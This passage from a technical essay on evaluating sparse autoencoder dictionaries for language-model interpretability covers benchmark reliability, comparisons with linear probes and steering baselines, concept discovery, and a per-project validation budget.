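| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, separation of attributes | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, success of the edit | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, top 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
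| SCR, top 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, top 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Those limits cover only the noise of the test, and variation between training seeds adds more. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each and found that only seven of 34 measures, four of them reconstruction measures, reliably distinguished the variants. On many of the others, a different variant scored best with each training seed.

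A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also used artificial activations built from known features. The data came from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark with 16,384 features that include realistic correlations and hierarchies. Sparse probing scores tracked how well a dictionary recovered the true directions, but they levelled off early. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every dictionary, while the average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

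Chanin recommends avoiding both spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma 2 2B, scores on both metrics fell during training when the test removed 500 latents.

This affects some earlier results. On pruned models, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili reported the largest drops in SCR and TPP, so those drops are weaker evidence of damage than they seemed. The good reputation of Matryoshka dictionaries also comes partly from these two tests, though they did well on absorption and RAVEL too.

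Sparse probing on the 113 datasets is the best of these tests for choosing between two dictionaries. A difference below 0.01 isn't a good reason to prefer either. These tests can miss failures on unusual tokens, such as the sequence starts where Goodfire's low-precision dictionaries failed.

### Comparisons with simple baselines

A dictionary can do well in every comparison with other dictionaries and still perform worse than a method that doesn't use one. For detecting a concept, the usual baseline is a linear probe on the full activation, which needs some labelled examples and a few seconds of training.

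Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE latents with plain logistic regression when there was little data, the labels were wrong, or the test data was unlike the training data. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE probes did worse in all of these conditions, even though one might hope that a small set of meaningful latents would help there. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also got negative results on a safety-relevant probing task in 2025, and announced in the title of its report that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

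Delisle and Tan provide newer figures for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four text classification tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single latent | 58.2% |
| Best 20 latents | 79.4% |
| Best 100 latents | 83.3% |
| 20 random latents | 45.5% |
| Full activation (4,096 numbers) | 86.4% |

The chosen latents contain relevant information, but a classifier using 100 of them scores three points lower than one using the full activation. The dictionary had 16,384 latents and little training data, so a better one might narrow the gap. The full activation is the better choice here for accuracy alone, but someone who wants to inspect what the classifier relies on may accept the lower score to get 100 readable inputs, provided the latents' labels have passed a separate test.

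Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. The main baselines for it are a written instruction and the difference in means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. According to Chanin, *AxBench* by Wu and colleagues (2025) found that both did better than SAE latents.

The choice of latent may explain part of that result. Wang and colleagues compared interpretability with steering across their 90 dictionaries and found a rank correlation of 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two dictionaries was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest at an L0 of about 50 and disappeared at high L0. They then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by 53% on average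 over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared among the selected latents.

Delisle and Tan's filter had a similar effect in some models. They tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five latents taken from the top 50. Excluding the latents aligned with PC1 raised the success rate from 0 to 32% on Pythia-1.4B but left it at about 65% on Gemma 2 2B. A poor steering result with one set of latents is therefore weak evidence against the whole dictionary.

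For a fair comparison on a user's own task, the probe and the latents should get the same training examples and test set. Cross-validation should set the regularisation for both, and the latents must be chosen using only training data. If a prompt could also do the task, the comparison should include one.

### The case for discovery

All of these comparisons start with a known concept. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find a concept that nobody has thought to label. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in the title of their paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. The same five authors also wrote a paper on using SAEs to generate hypotheses.

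Suppose a company wants to know why users abandon some conversations with its model. A researcher can encode 5,000 abandoned conversations and 5,000 completed ones, then list the latents that are active much more often in one group. The latents' labels may suggest an explanation that no one had considered, such as repeated apologies or an unexpected change of language.

With 32,768 latents and a significance level of 0.01, about 330 latents would appear to differ by chance even if the two groups were identical. The researcher should use half the conversations to find candidates and test a short list on the other half. The researcher should also check the candidates without the dictionary, for example by having people count apologies in the text.

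This last step makes discovery more tolerant of the weaknesses described above. If a latent is unstable or poorly labeled, the independent count will either confirm or reject the pattern. A missing latent is harder to handle, because nothing in the results shows that a pattern was overlooked. Running a second dictionary trained with a different seed is one way to find more of these overlooked patterns.

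I find the argument for discovery convincing, but it still needs testing against simple alternatives. One very easy alternative is to give a language model samples from both groups and ask how they differ.

### A validation budget

Publishers of dictionaries have usually measured the properties that are the same for every user, but users need to remeasure those that depend on their own text, concepts and purpose. The costs below are for a dictionary with 32,768 latents for Llama-3.1-8B, evaluated on an H100, and assume the training section's speed and price.

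| Question | What a publisher has usually done | What the user should do | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it load correctly? | published L0, FVU and delta loss | repeat them with the loading tests | about 5 minutes of GPU time |
| How large is the error outside PC1? | ordinary FVU, sometimes with extreme tokens excluded | compute both versions of FVU on a million tokens of the project's text | under a minute |
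| Are the chosen latents stable? | usually one seed | match them against a second dictionary | minutes, or 1.8 GPU-hours ($5) to train one |
| Are the labels right? | automated labels, with scores for a sample | measure precision and recall on 50 examples each | about 15 minutes of reading per latent |
| Would a random model give the same result? | rarely tested | train a control dictionary, if the claim is about what the model learned | 1.8 GPU-hours ($5) |
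| Is it better than another dictionary? | SAEBench scores for some releases | compare sparse probing scores, ignoring differences below 0.01 | none if the scores are public |
| Does it help with the task? | demonstrations such as steering | compare it with a linear probe, a difference in means or a prompt | minutes of GPU time, plus labelled examples |

Someone who trains a dictionary also has to do the evaluation that a publisher would otherwise do. This includes measuring L0, FVU and delta loss on held-out text and, ideally, training a second seed from the same stored activations, which adds 69 minutes.

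For a project that relies on ten published latents, the reading takes about two and a half hours and the GPU work takes less than two hours, including a second dictionary. The random-model control is worth adding only when the project includes a claim about what the model has learned. A project that uses latents only as search terms can skip the control and use the time to check recall.
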